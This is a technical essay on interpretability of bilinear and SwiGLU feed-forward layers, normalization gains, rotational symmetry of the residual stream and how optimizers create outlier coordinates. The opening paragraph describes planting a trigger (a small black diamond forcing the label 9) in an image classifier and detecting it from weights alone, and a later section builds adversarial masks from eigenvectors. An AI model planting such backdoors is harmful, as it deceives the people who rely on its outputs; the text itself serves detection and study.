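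In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use a standard result about polynomials to show that two bilinear layers compute the same function if and only if their symmetric tensors are equal. They used this result to build a similarity score that deliberately ignores whether one neuron or many carry out a computation. In one test, they trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. The score detected the change from the weights alone, but comparing outputs on ordinary pictures did not reveal it.

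The tensor also suggests units other than neurons. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, so the output along w is

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each term depends only on the input's projection onto one eigenvector. Keeping the terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q for that number of terms.

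The eigenvectors describe a neuron differently from its gate and up weights. For example, a neuron with two input coordinates might have gate weights g = (1, 0), up weights u = (0.6, 0.8) and a down weight of 1. Its symmetric interaction matrix has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0). The eigenvectors are (2, 1)/√5, with eigenvalue 0.8, and (1, −2)/√5, with eigenvalue −0.2. For the input (1, 2), the gate input is 1 and the up input is 2.2, so the neuron's value is their product, 2.2. Each eigenvector contributes its eigenvalue times the squared projection of the input onto it. These contributions are 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.56 and −0.2 × 1.8 = −0.36, which sum to the same 2.2.

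A neuron with a down weight of 1 has eigenvalues (g · u ± |g||u|)/2. Unless g and u are parallel, one is positive and the other is negative. If g and u have equal length, the eigenvectors point along their sum and difference. Both eigenvectors are needed to describe a neuron that detects two things occurring together, because the one with the positive eigenvalue responds to either thing and the one with the negative eigenvalue cancels that response when only one is present.

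| | Neurons | Eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to | all output directions | one output direction |
| Contribution to the output | product of two readings | eigenvalue times the square of one reading |
| Perpendicular to one another | not usually | always |
| Number, with 512 residual coordinates and 2,048 neurons | 2,048 | up to 512 for each output direction |
| Effect of folding a normalization gain into the weights | same neurons, same values | different eigenvectors |

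The last row holds because the eigenvectors must be perpendicular. Folding a gain into the weights stretches some input axes relative to others and changes the angles between directions, so the eigenvectors of the new matrix split the same function into different terms.

### Does the function determine its neurons?

The weights give the tensor as a sum with one term per neuron, each built from the three vectors d, g and u. A matrix can be written in many ways as a sum of terms built from two vectors, because we can mix the vectors without changing the total. Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, explain that sums of terms built from three vectors tend to be unique, apart from order and scale, if there are few enough terms.

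The best-known guarantee of uniqueness is Kruskal's condition, which covers up to (3n − 2)/2 terms for a generic n × n × n tensor (one outside a set of exceptions with zero volume). With n = 4,096 this is 6,143 terms, well below the 11,008 neurons in each layer of Llama 2 7B. A sum with more terms may still be unique, because Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not always necessary. *Overview of Constrained PARAFAC Models* (2014) notes that it is not necessary when there are more than three terms. Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011), in *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*, proved generic uniqueness for up to n²/4 terms when n is a power of two. For n = 4,096 that allows about 4.2 million neurons.

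These theorems treat the gate and up indices as separate, but the layer's function determines only the symmetric tensor. In that tensor, each neuron contributes the outer product of the vector d and the rank-2 matrix (guᵀ + ugᵀ)/2. *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (2013) gives conditions for a sum of terms of this kind to have a unique decomposition when the terms are generic, and *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (2018) gives conditions that are easy to verify. A theorem about generic terms doesn't automatically cover symmetric ones, because symmetric matrices are a zero-volume subset of all matrices, which such a theorem may exclude. Still, the neurons' free parameters would outnumber the tensor's distinct entries only beyond about 2.8 million neurons. At ordinary widths, the tensor for generic weights therefore probably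 determines a single set of neurons, though the parameter count doesn't prove it.

Trained weights may not be generic. Suppose two neurons have the same down weights, with inputs a and b to one and c and d to the other. Since

ab + cd = (a + c)b + c(d − b)

a different pair of neurons gives the same output. Studying a single direction w creates this ambiguity throughout the layer, because it reduces each neuron's down weights to one number. The eigenvectors are one of many ways to split up that single output, whereas the neurons have to account for every output at once.

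Finding the neurons from the function is harder than showing that they are unique. Kothari and colleagues' method handles generic tensors with just under 2n terms, but Llama 2 7B has 2.7n neurons per layer. Anyone with the weights can read the neurons off directly, so the difficulty matters more for methods that learn new components from data. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes activations through quadratic functions. Its method recovered stable subspaces even though the individual components differed.

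### The experiments of Pearce and colleagues

The 2026 survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensors in language models. Most of the evidence on reading bilinear layers through their eigenvectors comes from Pearce and colleagues, including Sharkey.

They began with small classifiers for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, each with one bilinear layer of 512 neurons. For each class, they took the output direction that raises its score and computed the eigenvectors of the interaction matrix. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detected the top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. The top eigenvector was similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. A handful of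 eigenvectors for each digit reproduced the model's accuracy to within about 0.01%.

To check the analysis against a known answer, one classifier judged whether an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The analysis found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed this similarity. The task suits a quadratic unit unusually well because such a unit responds equally to a pattern and its negative.

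The eigenvectors also showed overfitting. In models trained without added noise, some of them were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Adding moderate noise during training removed these patterns and raised accuracy from 97.6% to 98.1%.

The researchers then used the weights to build adversarial masks, patterns that make the model misclassify the images they are added to. An eigenvector for one digit often overlaps with eigenvectors for others, so the researchers took the top ten eigenvectors and computed a pattern for each that activates it but not the other nine. This didn't require training or running the model. The masks lowered accuracy more than random rearrangements of the same pixels did, and shifted the errors towards the intended digit. For a model trained without noise, a mask worked even when restricted to edge pixels that fewer than 1% of images use. These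 results show that the eigenvectors affect the model's decisions, as well as looking meaningful to people.

Language models have no short list of classes, so Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from SAEs. They studied a feature that fires on negations such as "not" and promotes positive words, in a 6-layer model with 33 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Features for negation and for negative sentiment interacted strongly with each other but hardly at all with themselves, so the output feature needed both. The interaction matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Predictions using only their eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 when counting only cases where the feature was active.

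A single bilinear neuron with almost perpendicular gate and up weights would also produce two eigenvalues of opposite sign and nearly equal size, so the circuit is easier to describe as one product, "negation times negative sentiment", than as two eigenvectors. That product needn't belong to an actual neuron, since Q sums contributions from the whole layer. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

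A broader test included two models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. When an SAE feature was active, one eigenvector predicted its strength with an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. These correlations depend heavily on how long the SAE trained. In one layer, training 16 times longer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the SAE's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Part of the simplicity therefore comes from the choice of output directions, which can't be found from the weights alone. Pearce and colleagues also warn that an eigenvector may combine several meanings, particularly when many eigenvalues are large and all the eigenvectors must be perpendicular. They didn't test whether eigenvectors are easier to interpret than the layer's own neurons.

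Dropping the nonlinearity raised the loss only slightly. In 6-layer models trained on the children's stories for the same number of epochs, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear layer, 1.332 for ReGLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer epochs to match the bilinear model. With equal training time, the difference in loss between the two shrank to 0.001.

### How much carries over to SwiGLU

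Pearce and colleagues converted an existing SwiGLU model, TinyLlama-1.1B, into a bilinear one. They replaced SiLU with z × sigmoid(βz) and lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of further training. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, which leaves half the plain product. After another 280 million tokens, the loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that kept SwiGLU, so perplexity was about 5% higher. They tried only one schedule, so a better one might narrow the gap. Researchers can analyse the converted model exactly, but its weights are no longer those of the original.

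For an unconverted model, an identity from Shi and Fu relates a SwiGLU layer exactly to the bilinear layer with the same weights. SiLU(z) equals z/2 + (z/2) tanh(z/2), so the SwiGLU output is half the bilinear output plus a remainder that changes sign when the input x does. Adding the SwiGLU outputs for x and −x cancels the remainder and leaves exactly the bilinear output. For example, if a neuron's gate and up inputs are 2 and 1 for x, they are −2 and −1 for −x. The neuron's values are then 1.76 and 0.24, which add up to 2, the product of the gate and up inputs.

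In the blog post *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, guydar describes SwiGLU as a bilinear layer with each neuron multiplied by sigmoid(g · x). guydar suggests that these gates give SwiGLU an additional privileged basis, but the elementwise product already privileges the same neurons. The gates mainly remove the freedom to rescale the gate weights or swap them with the other input weights.

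In an appendix to that post, guydar argues that an input direction with a strong effect in the bilinear layer keeps at least half its strength in the SwiGLU layer, for either x or −x. This holds for x of any size, although the proof assumes that the input becomes arbitrarily large. The SwiGLU outputs for x and −x always add up to the bilinear output, so at least one of them is at least half as long as the bilinear output.

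This guarantee doesn't determine which of the two inputs produces the strong output, and a model may never encounter −x. SwiGLU multiplies each neuron's term in Q by that neuron's own sigmoid, so the effective interaction matrix and its eigenvectors change from token to token. The same quadratic form helps explain the extreme values in some residual coordinates of Llama and Qwen models, but that doesn't justify using the eigenvectors of the full bilinear matrix to explain what a SwiGLU layer does on a given text.

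### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, keeps the product of two readings of the input but adds a different nonlinearity, the selection of a few neurons for each token. The neurons come from a very large pool that replaces the feed-forward layer. The layer compresses its input to 128 numbers and uses them to score every neuron. It does this in 16 parallel channels and keeps the eight highest-scoring neurons in each. Each selected neuron multiplies its score by a second linear reading of the input and writes the result along its down weights. The largest configuration has about 200,000 neurons per layer and uses 128 of them for each token.

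Schug calls the neurons linear because they are linear once the scores are fixed. The scores are also linear in the input, so each selected neuron is bilinear. But selection removes some of the bilinear layer's freedom, because rescaling one neuron's score or swapping its two readings would change which neurons are selected.

Schug compared the design with ungated and SwiGLU layers and with two mixture-of-experts designs, which also activate only part of the layer for each token. Across four computing budgets and models of up to 4 billion parameters, the design's perplexity was competitive or better. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, adding an activation function to the neurons worsened perplexity from 18.2 to 20.6 with SiLU, 20.8 with GELU and 21.1 with ReLU. Choosing the top neurons evidently provides enough nonlinearity. Schug matched the designs by number of arithmetic operations, but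 current hardware may run such sparse layers more slowly than dense ones.

Schug also examined a 4-layer model trained on children's stories, and used the selected neurons' scores to identify what the layer was doing at each token. Related words, such as names and pronouns, or different animals, tended to have similar sets of scores. In prompts such as "The turtle was", replacing the scores with those from a prompt about another noun shifted the prediction towards that noun's adjective. The effect was moderate, and larger at the noun than at the last word. These experiments support interpreting groups of neurons that are active together, but they don't test whether each neuron has a meaning of its own.

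## LayerNorm and RMSNorm with a gain for each coordinate

Gated and bilinear layers have a privileged neuron basis, but like attention, they interact with the residual stream only through matrices. These matrices can absorb a rotation of the stream. Normalization is the only common step that treats the residual coordinates individually, because it multiplies each one by its own learned gain. In most current open-weight models, we can move these gains into the next matrix, and then nothing in the function the model computes depends on the residual axes. Gemma and OLMo models also normalize what each layer writes to the stream, and no matrix can absorb the gains there.

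### Three steps, two of which depend on the coordinates

For a vector x with d coordinates and gains γ, RMSNorm computes

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ × xᵢ ÷ √(mean of x²)

LayerNorm, the older operation, first subtracts the mean m of the coordinates and usually adds a learned offset β at the end:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ × (xᵢ − m) ÷ √(mean of (x − m)²) + βᵢ

A step commutes with a rotation if rotating before it gives the same result as rotating after it.

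| Step | Used by | Rotations it commutes with |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | LayerNorm | those that send (1, 1, …, 1) to itself or its negative |
| Divide by the root mean square | both | all |
| Multiply by the gains | both | those that mix only coordinates with equal gains |

A rotation preserves a vector's length, so it also preserves the root mean square, which is the length divided by √d. The offsets don't break this rotational symmetry because we can replace them with rotated offsets.

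When the gains differ between coordinates, rotating a vector before RMSNorm can give a different result from rotating it afterwards. Suppose x = (3, 4), the gains are 2 and 1, and a 45-degree rotation sends (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). The root mean square of x is 3.54, so dividing gives (0.85, 1.13), and applying the gains gives (1.70, 1.13). Rotating that gives (0.4, 2.0). If we rotate first, x becomes (−0.71, 4.95), which has the same root mean square. Dividing then gives (−0.2, 1.4), and applying the gains gives (−0.4, 1.4). The gains cause the difference, since without them both orders give (−0.2, 1.4).

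Even without gains, LayerNorm gives different results depending on whether we rotate before or after normalizing. It turns (3, 4) into (−1, 1), and rotating that by 45° counterclockwise gives (−1.41, 0). If we rotate (3, 4) first, LayerNorm gives (−1, 1) again. *KroQuant* (2026) includes the same comparison for random vectors with 64 coordinates. The largest discrepancy was 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, which is rounding error, and of order 1 for LayerNorm.

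Subtracting the mean favours a single direction rather than a set of axes. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) point out in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* that it removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1). They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through five models with LayerNorm and two Llama models with RMSNorm. On average, the hidden vectors in all seven were already nearly perpendicular to that direction, so subtracting the mean changes little in a trained model.

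### What explicit gains allow

A rotation that doesn't commute with the current gains is still harmless if a different set of gains can compensate for it. In the example, no set can. The gain step in the rotated coordinates would have to be the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which turns (−0.2, 1.4) into the correct (0.4, 2.0). RMSNorm stores only one gain per coordinate, so it cannot represent the two entries of 0.5 that mix the coordinates.

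Sweeney proves the general version for a whole transformer whose gains stay explicit. If no two residual coordinates have the same gain in every normalization layer, the only rotations that work with new gains are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip signs. In the proof, the rotation must turn each layer's diagonal gain matrix into another diagonal matrix, so every new axis must be an eigenvector of all the gain matrices. Under the condition on the gains, the old axes are the only such eigenvectors.

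LayerNorm allows fewer sign flips than RMSNorm because it also subtracts the mean. Flipping the sign of the first coordinate of (3, 4) leaves its root mean square at 3.54 but changes its mean from 3.5 to 0.5. LayerNorm therefore allows permutations, but signs can only flip all together, and only if the offsets flip too. For a stream with 4,096 coordinates, LayerNorm allows two sign patterns, including the unflipped one, compared with 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ for RMSNorm.

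Sweeney tested whether real models meet the condition on the gains by comparing the stored gains of five public checkpoints, with no rounding or tolerance.

| Checkpoint | Most coordinates sharing a gain in one layer | Residual coordinates | Normalization layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 345 | 2,048 | 33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 308 | 2,048 | 33 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 124 | 960 | 65 |
| SmolLM2-360M-Instruct | 108 | 960 | 65 |
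| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2 | 2,048 | 45 |

The ties within single layers presumably come from low-precision storage, which rounds nearby gains to the same value. No two coordinates share a gain in every layer in any of the five models, so the theorem applies to all five. But the census doesn't measure how far apart the gains are. If two coordinates had gains within 1% of each other in every layer, rotating one into the other wouldn't be an exact symmetry, but it would barely change the function.

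Sweeney also applied random signed permutations to larger models and measured how much their logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities, changed on five short prompts. The largest change in any logit was 0.00010 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.00007 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.00013 for Llama-2-7B-chat, all consistent with rounding. Independent sign flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed a logit by 105.8. These tests confirm that signed permutations are symmetries of RMSNorm models, but only the proof can rule out other symmetries, and it assumes that the gains remain in the normalization layers.

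### Folding the gains into the next matrix

Most current open-weight models are pre-norm: each layer takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input, while the stream itself stays unnormalized. The gains are therefore always followed by a matrix multiplication. The matrices are the query, key and value matrices in attention, the gate and up matrices in the feed-forward layer, and the unembedding, which produces the logits, after the last block. Multiplying by the gains and then by a matrix W is the same as multiplying by W with each column scaled by the corresponding gain. Folding means storing this scaled matrix in place of W and setting the gains to 1.

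In the same example, suppose a neuron has gate weights (0.5, 1). It receives the vector (1.70, 1.13), so its gate input is 0.5 × 1.70 + 1 × 1.13 = 1.98. Folding the gain into the weights changes them to (1, 1), and the neuron then receives (0.85, 1.13), which again gives 1.98. The rotation now leaves the gate input at 1.98, with rotated weights (0, 1.41) and rotated vector (−0.2, 1.4).

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) states the result for a whole network and calls it computational invariance. Once the gains are folded, any rotation can be applied to every token embedding and to the output of every matrix that writes to the stream, as long as its inverse is applied in every matrix that reads from the stream. The stream stays rotated throughout, because it starts out rotated and every layer adds a rotated version of what it added before. The rotation doesn't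 change the root mean square that each normalization divides by, and the unembedding undoes the rotation at the end, so the logits are unchanged for every input.

The same method covers pre-norm models with LayerNorm. Ashkboos and colleagues subtract the mean from each embedding and build the same subtraction into every matrix that writes to the stream. The stream then always has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm with gains and offsets that the next layer can absorb. If a model uses the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, folding the last gains changes only the unembedding, so the folded model has to store two matrices.

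The residual coordinates of an ordinary pre-norm model therefore have no architectural privilege by the symmetry test. The gains privilege the coordinates in which the model is stored, but the same function can also be stored without gains. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that the function doesn't even fix the number of coordinates, since we can embed the stream in a wider one without changing the output.

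Finding out whether the gains helped to align a model's activations with the axes during training requires experiments that change the gains before training starts. Folding the gains into the weights of a finished model doesn't answer this question.

### What rotated models reveal about the residual axes

SliceGPT uses this symmetry to compress models. It rotates the residual stream to align its axes with the directions in which the activations vary most, then deletes the coordinates that vary least. Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its zero-shot performance. Each block gets its own rotation, so the compressed model needs an extra matrix on the residual connection to convert from one basis to the next.

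Variation along a direction is an imperfect guide to its importance, so Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, also consider how strongly the model's output responds to each direction. They measured the damage from pruning as the KL divergence between the original and pruned models' next-token probabilities, which is zero when the two agree. At a 10% pruning rate, their method reduced this divergence from 0.75 to 0.40 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Both methods compute a new basis first instead of looking for unimportant coordinates in the stored one.

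Rotation can also remove the outliers that make four-bit storage difficult. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) folds the gains and then rotates the stream with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude, so each new coordinate mixes all the old ones in equal proportion. A plot of the input to the feed-forward layer in the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B shows large outliers in the original model and none after the rotation, although the two versions compute the same function. With everything stored in four bits, the perplexity of Llama 2 70B rose by at most 0.47. More recent compression methods, including *ConQuR* (2026) and *PrismQuant* (2026), still begin by folding the gains and merging a rotation into the weights.

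The high kurtosis of residual coordinates is therefore another property of the stored form. Rotation preserves the directions in which the activations are unusually large, but those directions no longer coincide with axes. A privileged basis observed in the residual stream is evidence that training aligned the activations with the axes, although the function doesn't require this alignment.

Comparisons of separately trained models also suggest that the stored axes mean little. Theus and colleagues looked for straight paths in weight space between two such models along which the loss stays low. Reordering units alone often leaves a barrier of high loss between the models. They found paths with little or no barrier between GPT-2 models and between vision transformers when they also rotated one model's residual stream to match the other's and aligned the neurons and attention heads.

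### Output norms, whose gains stay put

Some models also normalize a layer's output s just before adding it to the stream:

new x = x + γ ⊙ (s ÷ root mean square of s)

Here ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. An addition follows these gains, so there is no next matrix to fold them into. Folding them back into the matrix that produced s also fails, because they would then act before the division and change the length used as the divisor.

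For example, with s = (3, 4) and gains 2 and 1, the layer should add (1.70, 1.13). Folding the gains backwards turns s into (6, 4), and dividing by its root mean square gives (1.18, 0.78), which is too short by a factor of 1.44. With s = (4, 3), the result is too short by a factor of 1.71. The factor changes from token to token, so no fixed change to the weights can correct the error.

A geometric argument shows what this does to rotations. Before the gains, every normalized output lies on a sphere of radius √d. The gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid whose principal axes are the coordinate axes. Rotating the stream tilts the ellipsoid, but whatever gains we choose, the layer can produce only ellipsoids that line up with the coordinate axes. If the gains all differ in size, the only rotations that keep the ellipsoid lined up are signed permutations. (This assumes that the layer's outputs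 cover enough directions to determine the ellipsoid.)

The residual coordinates of these models therefore have architectural privilege. The gains alone cause it, since an output norm without gains commutes with every rotation. We could still rotate such a model by replacing each set of output gains with a full matrix, but that would change its architecture. How much the privilege matters depends on how unequal the output gains are. Sweeney's census includes no model of this kind.

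BERT and the original transformer normalize the residual stream itself after each addition. The gains therefore also act on what the residual connection carries forward, so folding them into the next layer's matrices isn't enough to remove them.

Two current families of open-weight models, OLMo and Gemma, use output norms. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 apply RMSNorm to the output of each attention and feed-forward layer (*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, 2026). Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output (*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, 2026), and Gemma 3 has the same output norms (*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, 2026). Gemma 4, the newest generation, comes in sizes from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026) and keeps this arrangement (Raschka, *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*).

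| Models | Norm on a layer's input | Norm on a layer's output | Can folding remove the gains on the stream? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | yes | no | yes | *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* |
| Qwen2.5 | yes | no | yes | *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* |
| Gemma 2 | yes | yes | only the input gains | *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* |
| Gemma 4 | yes | yes | only the input gains | Raschka |
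| OLMo 2 and 3 | no | yes | no, except before the unembedding | *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* |

Component names in the code can be misleading. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* warns that in Llama and Qwen models, post_attention_layernorm normalizes the feed-forward layer's input. In Gemma 2, the component with that name normalizes the attention layer's output. A pair of norms around the feed-forward layer, one before it and one after, is a more reliable sign of output norms than the name.

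Output norms also make it harder to measure how much each part of a layer contributes. Before a neuron's output (its value times its down weights) reaches the stream, the norm multiplies it by the gains and divides it by a number that depends on the token. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* gives an example from attention in OLMo 3, where adding up the heads' contributions without the norm overshot the layer's true output by a factor of about three. Multiplying each contribution by the gains and dividing it by that token's root mean square brought the ratio to 0.9999. This correction is exact for a given token, but it can't be built into the weights because the root mean square changes with the text.

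Many models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, also normalize queries and keys. In Qwen3, each head applies RMSNorm to its query and key vectors, with a gain for each of the head's 128 coordinates. These gains don't affect the residual axes, because a rotation of the residual stream cancels out before the queries and keys are computed. They restrict rotations of the queries and keys themselves, because the next step is the position-dependent rotation, not a learned matrix that could undo them. *Influence-Inspired Spectral Rotations for Extreme Low-Bit LLM Quantization* (2026) avoids this restriction in Qwen3-0.6B by replacing the gains with a full matrix that also undoes the added rotation before the position-dependent one.

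### Coordinate lists and steering vectors

Researchers sometimes summarize a finding by listing the residual coordinates with the largest values. They also publish steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its residual stream. A steering vector is a direction, so it works in the model it came from whether or not the axes are special, but which of its coordinates are largest depends on the form in which the model is stored.

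Sweeney tested this on TinyLlama with steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. After a random signed permutation of the model and the vectors, the steering effects changed by less than 0.00003 on average. The lists of the ten largest coordinates before and after the permutation had at most 0.05 entries in common on average, about as many as two random lists of ten out of 2,048. For a refusal direction in Llama 2, translating the list through the known permutation restored all ten coordinates. After a general rotation, no such translation exists because each old coordinate becomes a mixture of many new ones.

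Moving a vector or a weight update to another checkpoint requires matching the signs of the coordinates as well as their order. Sweeney trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, to classify sentiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, then moved it to a copy of the model with reordered and sign-flipped coordinates. The adapter's accuracy was 0.945 in the original model and 0.944 in the copy when both the order and the signs were corrected. When only the order was corrected, accuracy fell to 0.523, no better than the model without the adapter.

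These tests used copies that compute the same function. When training has made the models different, the result depends on whether they come from the same base model. When Sweeney matched coordinates by the correlation of their activations, models fine-tuned from the same base kept 96% to 100% of their coordinates in place. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on every coordinate, but matched the separately pretrained Qwen2-1.5B on only 0.2%. Researchers can therefore usually copy a vector unchanged between models with the same base, though it may not work as well. A sentiment vector from Qwen2.5-1.5B had an effect of 1.18 in the Math version, compared with 1.72 for a vector computed in the Math version itself.

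Hardly any coordinates correspond across separate pretraining runs. Between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, Sweeney found that 28 of 896 coordinates kept the same partner and the same relative sign on three kinds of text. Ten of these had the opposite sign to their partners. When the sign flip was taken into account, changing one of the ten in one model and its partner in the other shifted the logits in weakly similar ways, with a correlation of 0.19. Without the flip, the correlation was about zero. A few residual coordinates may therefore have recognizable counterparts, which fits the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for the original axes, but a list of coordinates from one model is almost useless for understanding another.

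### Why the neurons don't change

Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the value of any feed-forward neuron on any token. A neuron's gate input is the dot product of its gate weights with the normalized stream, and rotating both vectors leaves the dot product unchanged, as with the 1.98 in the example. The same is true of the up input. The neuron's down weights are rotated too, so its output is in the new coordinates. Sweeney proves this for both gated and ungated layers. A claim that a neuron responds to a certain kind of text therefore holds in every rotated copy of the model, whereas a claim about a residual coordinate may hold only in the original.

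QuaRot treats the two spaces differently for this reason. Its rotation of the residual stream adds no computation when the model runs, because it is merged into the weights. The neurons' values still have outliers, but a rotation there can't be fully merged into the weights. QuaRot therefore rotates those values while the model is running and merges the inverse rotation into the down projection.

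## Training without outlier coordinates: Adam, Muon and single-gain RMSNorm

Folding the gains shows that an ordinary pre-norm transformer computes a function with no preferred residual axes. In trained models, though, a few residual coordinates are often many times larger than the rest, which would almost never happen along randomly chosen axes. Something about training must therefore align the activations with the axes. Evidence suggests that both the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the separate gain for each coordinate contribute. Removing only one usually leaves large outliers.

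### What Elhage and colleagues ruled out

Tim Dettmers reported that certain residual coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues asked why these large values lie along the coordinate axes. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value on at least one token in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

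LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of outlier coordinates because it treats the residual coordinates individually. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with an RMSNorm that has one gain for the whole vector. The model performed just as well, but its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. Outliers evidently don't require separate gains or mean subtraction.

Limited numerical precision was another possible cause. Computers lose accuracy when they add a small number to a much larger one, so a network might benefit from keeping features of different sizes in different coordinates. But rotating all the weights of the finished single-gain model changed its loss, about 3.02, by far less than the loss varies between random seeds, so the finished model doesn't need its original axes.

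Precision could still matter during training, when gradients also vary enormously in size. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, so all the layers shared a basis different from the stream's. The other used a different rotation for every read and write.

| Training run | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis at the feed-forward layers' input |
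|---|---|---|
| No rotation | far above 3 | far above 3 |
| One shared rotation | about 3 | about as high as without rotation |
| Independent rotations | about 3 | slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

Both models trained as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need a privileged residual basis to learn. With the shared rotation, the outliers followed the axes in which the layers' weights are stored. If precision in the stream were the cause, the outliers should have followed the stream's own axes, because the layers' outputs are added along those axes. With independent rotations, the layers had no common axes along which to reinforce one another's outliers, and the effect nearly disappeared.

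That left the Adam optimizer, which rescales the update to each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues considered it the strongest remaining source of axis dependence, but they hadn't trained a model without it and couldn't rule out an unidentified mechanism.

### Why Adam depends on the axes and Muon does not

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. At each step it changes the weight by

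−η × m ÷ (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives all the weights steps of roughly similar size, even if some have much smaller gradients than others. On the first step, m ÷ √v is simply +1 or −1, so only the gradient's sign matters.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It averages the matrix's gradients over time and factors the result as G = UΣVᵀ. U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly G stretches different directions. Muon then uses UVᵀ as the update, which is G with every singular value set to 1.

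Suppose a matrix writes to a stream with two coordinates, one row for each, and its gradient has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). On the first step, Adam and Muon both turn this into (1, 0) and (0, 1), leaving aside the sign and the learning rate. If we now rotate the stream with the matrix R whose rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the gradient's rows become (2.4, −0.8) and (3.2, 0.6). Muon's update is then (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is the old update rotated by R. Adam's update is (1, −1) and (1, 1), and rotating it back gives (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4) instead of the original (1, 0) and (0, 1).

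In general, rotating the stream by R turns the gradient G into RG = (RU)ΣVᵀ, so Muon's update changes from UVᵀ to RUVᵀ. The same reasoning applies to matrices that read from the stream, where the rotation acts on the other side, and to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose update is proportional to the gradient.

Suppose a model has a single gain in each normalization layer, its initial weights are random with no preferred orientation, and rotating the stream would rotate every update in the same way. Training is then as likely to produce any rotated version of the trained model as the model itself. The model's activations therefore point in random directions relative to the axes, so their kurtosis should be about 3. If the kurtosis is consistently much higher, at least one of these conditions must have failed.

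The prediction doesn't extend to the neurons. If a layer's hidden vector were rotated, Muon's update would also rotate with it, but the elementwise product in SwiGLU does not commute with rotation, so the architecture privileges the neuron basis under any optimizer.

### SGD and rotated versions of Adam

The most direct test of the optimizer's effect is to train the same model once with Adam and once with SGD. In a transformer with 12 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD and momentum (a running average of the gradients). SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so this test is practical only in a small model.

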